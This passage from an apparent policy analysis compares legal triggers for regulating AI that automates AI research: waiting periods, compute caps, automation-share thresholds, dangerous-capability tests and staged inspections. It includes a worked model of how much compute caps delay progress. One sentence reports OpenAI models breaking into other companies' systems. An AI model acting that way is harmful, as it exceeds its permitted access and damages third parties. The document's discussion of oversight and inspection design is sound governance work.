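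Triggers based on capability would still need an index. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. But later training can make a model a much better researcher without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a rule based on perplexity alone would not capture that improvement.

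It also matters whose frontier a model must advance. If the law compares a model with the best in the industry, a developer that is far behind could make a large leap and start using the new model the same day without triggering regulation. The leap would count if the law instead compared the model with the developer's own earlier models.

The second term to define is "use" in research. Writing training code clearly counts. It is less clear whether the new model may generate training data for its successor, grade another model's answers, or review code that people wrote. A developer might also train a small model to imitate the new one and use the small model for the research. Because safety work is exempt, developers could relabel capability research as safety research, as they could if the share of research done by AI excluded safety research. A rule that bars any output of the new model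 from capability research during the wait would be stricter but easier to check, because logs record where a model's output goes.

Despite these gaps, the waiting period gives developers good notice. A developer knows when it will finish training a model and can plan around a fixed number of days. The number is also the same for every company, regardless of its records.

Reactions to the proposal were mixed. Freedom Bunker observes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large part of any company's lead. This matters less among companies under the same law, because a rival two months behind must wait too. It matters more against Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at most six to 12 months behind. At 45 days per generation, the waits would add up to half a year after four generations. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused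 Anthropic of missing its own schedule and then asking the government to make competitors wait for it.

The day the essay was published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different plan, according to Diario TI. Companies would agree on standards among themselves, with no specific role for the government. Such an agreement could include a waiting period, but it would bind only the companies that chose to join.

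### A limit on computing for capability research

Bodkin and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues that would cap the computing power used for capabilities research and impose a waiting period before a developer may use a model for AI research. The cap would limit how much research a company can do, whether people or models do it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a developer's computing among serving customers, improving capabilities, and doing safety research. Under a cap on computing for improving capabilities, the company could still use more for customers and safety research. It would have to choose which capabilities experiments were worth running, and it couldn't avoid the limit by launching more agents, provided the cap counted the computing used to run the agents as well as their experiments.

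A cap on computing for capability research may delay AI progress less than expected. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models such a cap using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the computing for capability research throughout would add only 4.1 months.

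The assumptions, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets out, explain why. A company's total computing doubles every six months. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because quadrupling the computing only doubles the pace. Research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months, and the amount accumulated by month *T* is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. Halving the computing multiplies capacity by about 0.71. The capped developer finishes when

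0.71 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

which gives a *T* of about 22.1 months instead of 18. The developer catches up quickly because half of its computing after six months is as much as all of its research computing at the start.

A cap on the amount of computing would slow research much more than a cap on the fraction. If the law froze the computing used for capability research at its level at the start of the scenario, the scenario would take nearly 32 months under the same assumptions, a delay of almost 14 months. A lawmaker who wants to slow research should therefore set the limit as an amount of computing and decide in advance how often to raise it.

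These figures come from a scenario, and nobody has measured how strongly the pace of research depends on computing. If better researchers can make up for missing chips more easily than assumed, a cap on computing would delay progress less. The scenario already includes a large effect of this kind, since with the same computing, research goes ten times as fast at its end as at its start. A fixed limit therefore permits faster progress as AI models improve.

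Computing is fairly easy to compare and to plan, which gives the cap an advantage on two of the four tests. Its weak point is that a company could record a capability experiment as safety research or as work for customers, and enforcing the law would require auditors who could tell the difference. A cap also affects research by people as much as research by agents, so Alder would face the same limit as Birch.

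### Dangerous capabilities, however a company built the model

Some people think the law should regulate what a model can do and ignore how its developer made it. A model that can help design a virus is equally dangerous whether people or AI agents wrote its training code. On this view, measuring the automation share and limiting research computing are both distractions.

Amodei takes something close to this view in his fifth principle. Diario TI reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing. A regulator could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values. Under his outline, government agencies or licensed testers would also examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. But he pairs this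 with the waiting period, so he evidently doesn't think testing the finished model is enough.

Tests for dangerous abilities are the trigger most closely tied to the harm. They would also cover the OpenAI models that broke into other companies' systems, as long as the tests came before internal use. Mandatory outside testing also weakens the incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan identified to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

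One argument against relying on capability tests alone is that they reveal a dangerous capability only once a model has it, and if research has sped up tenfold, the next model may be almost ready by then. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, which people who followed the research might have noticed. thezvi supports testing but points out that the major developers already test before release, and that requiring tests by law doesn't guarantee that a bad result will have consequences.

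### The triggers side by side

The table applies the four tests to each option. The entries are judgements, and most would improve if an outside body set the definitions and did the checking.

| Trigger | Follows the risk? | Comparable across firms? | Hard to game? | Known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | Partly; a better sign of weak oversight than of pace | Only with one definition and shared grading | No, unless auditors check the tasks | Partly; it can jump with a new model |
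| Measured speed-up | Well for pace, poorly for oversight | Only with a common baseline | Partly; depends on which models count | No |
| Ability to do AI research | Early, with false alarms | Only with common tests | Partly, if outsiders run the tests | Partly; after training |
| Waiting period | Well for pace; the delay grows with the new model's effect | Yes, given a common index | Depends on what counts as use | Yes |
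| Cap on research computing | Loosely; better models get more from the same chips | Fairly well | Partly; firms can relabel research | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Closest to the harm, but late | Only with common tests | Partly, if outsiders run the tests | No |

Of the six triggers, only the share measures how far people have handed over the work to AI. It has no clear advantage on the other tests, and the waiting period does better on notice and comparability.

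### Combining triggers

A law can use one measure to choose which companies to inspect and another to decide what to require of them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan look for policies that would have few downsides if the risks turn out to be overblown. Using the share of AI research done by AI only to trigger inspections fits that description, because a false alarm would take up only some staff time at a harmless company.

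In the earlier example, ten of 100 companies were heading for a dangerous acceleration, and a 50% share flagged nine of them along with 54 harmless companies. Suppose inspectors now visit all 63, correctly identify eight of the nine and wrongly suspect six of the 54. The duty then falls on 14 companies, instead of the 63 that would have had to comply if the share alone had imposed it. But the inspectors miss one dangerous company that the share had flagged, and they have to carry out 63 inspections.

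Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government would need few studies the size of METR's at Anthropic. Five would take one person about 140 weeks, compared with more than 33 years for 63. A government could afford five if it could find the people.

What the inspectors measure should depend on the duty. They should measure the speed-up for a rule meant to slow research, and dangerous capabilities for a rule that blocks a release. Neither shows whether staff still understand the research. If the duty is human supervision, the inspectors should base their decision on evidence of supervision, such as comprehension audits or a check on who reviewed a sample of changes. Otherwise a company like Dogwood, whose experienced staff review everything, could fail an inspection because its research was going well.

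A two-stage rule also gives companies less reason to manipulate the share. Under the sharp threshold described earlier, a developer at 49% that handed a few more tasks to AI lost about 8% of its output. If crossing 50% brings only an inspection, the developer has much less to gain by splitting or relabelling tasks. It can still try to impress the inspectors, but they can look at the work itself.

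The obvious drawback of inspections is delay. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Earlier in the year, the share of work led by Claude was rising by about four percentage points a month. At that rate, a company's share could rise another ten points during an equally long inspection. A waiting period could give inspectors time to complete their work. If they began when a developer finished training a much more capable model, a study like METR's would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Amodei's proposal lets an agency extend the wait, and a high share combined with poor audit results would be a sensible reason to do so.

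Lawmakers also have to decide whether an inspection requires both a high share and a new, much more capable model, or just one of them. Requiring both would mean few inspections of harmless companies, but would never reach Elm, whose share is 20%. If either is enough, Elm will be inspected with its next large model. Adding a few random inspections would cover companies that meet neither condition and give the regulator a sample for judging whether its thresholds select the right companies.

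The combination fails if the second stage has no deadline. A company could dispute the findings for months while its agents kept working, or withhold records that inspectors need, as Anthropic did with some information it considered too sensitive for METR. To give the company a reason to help inspectors finish, the law could impose the supervision duty by default when an inspection ends without a result, and lift it once the inspectors are satisfied.
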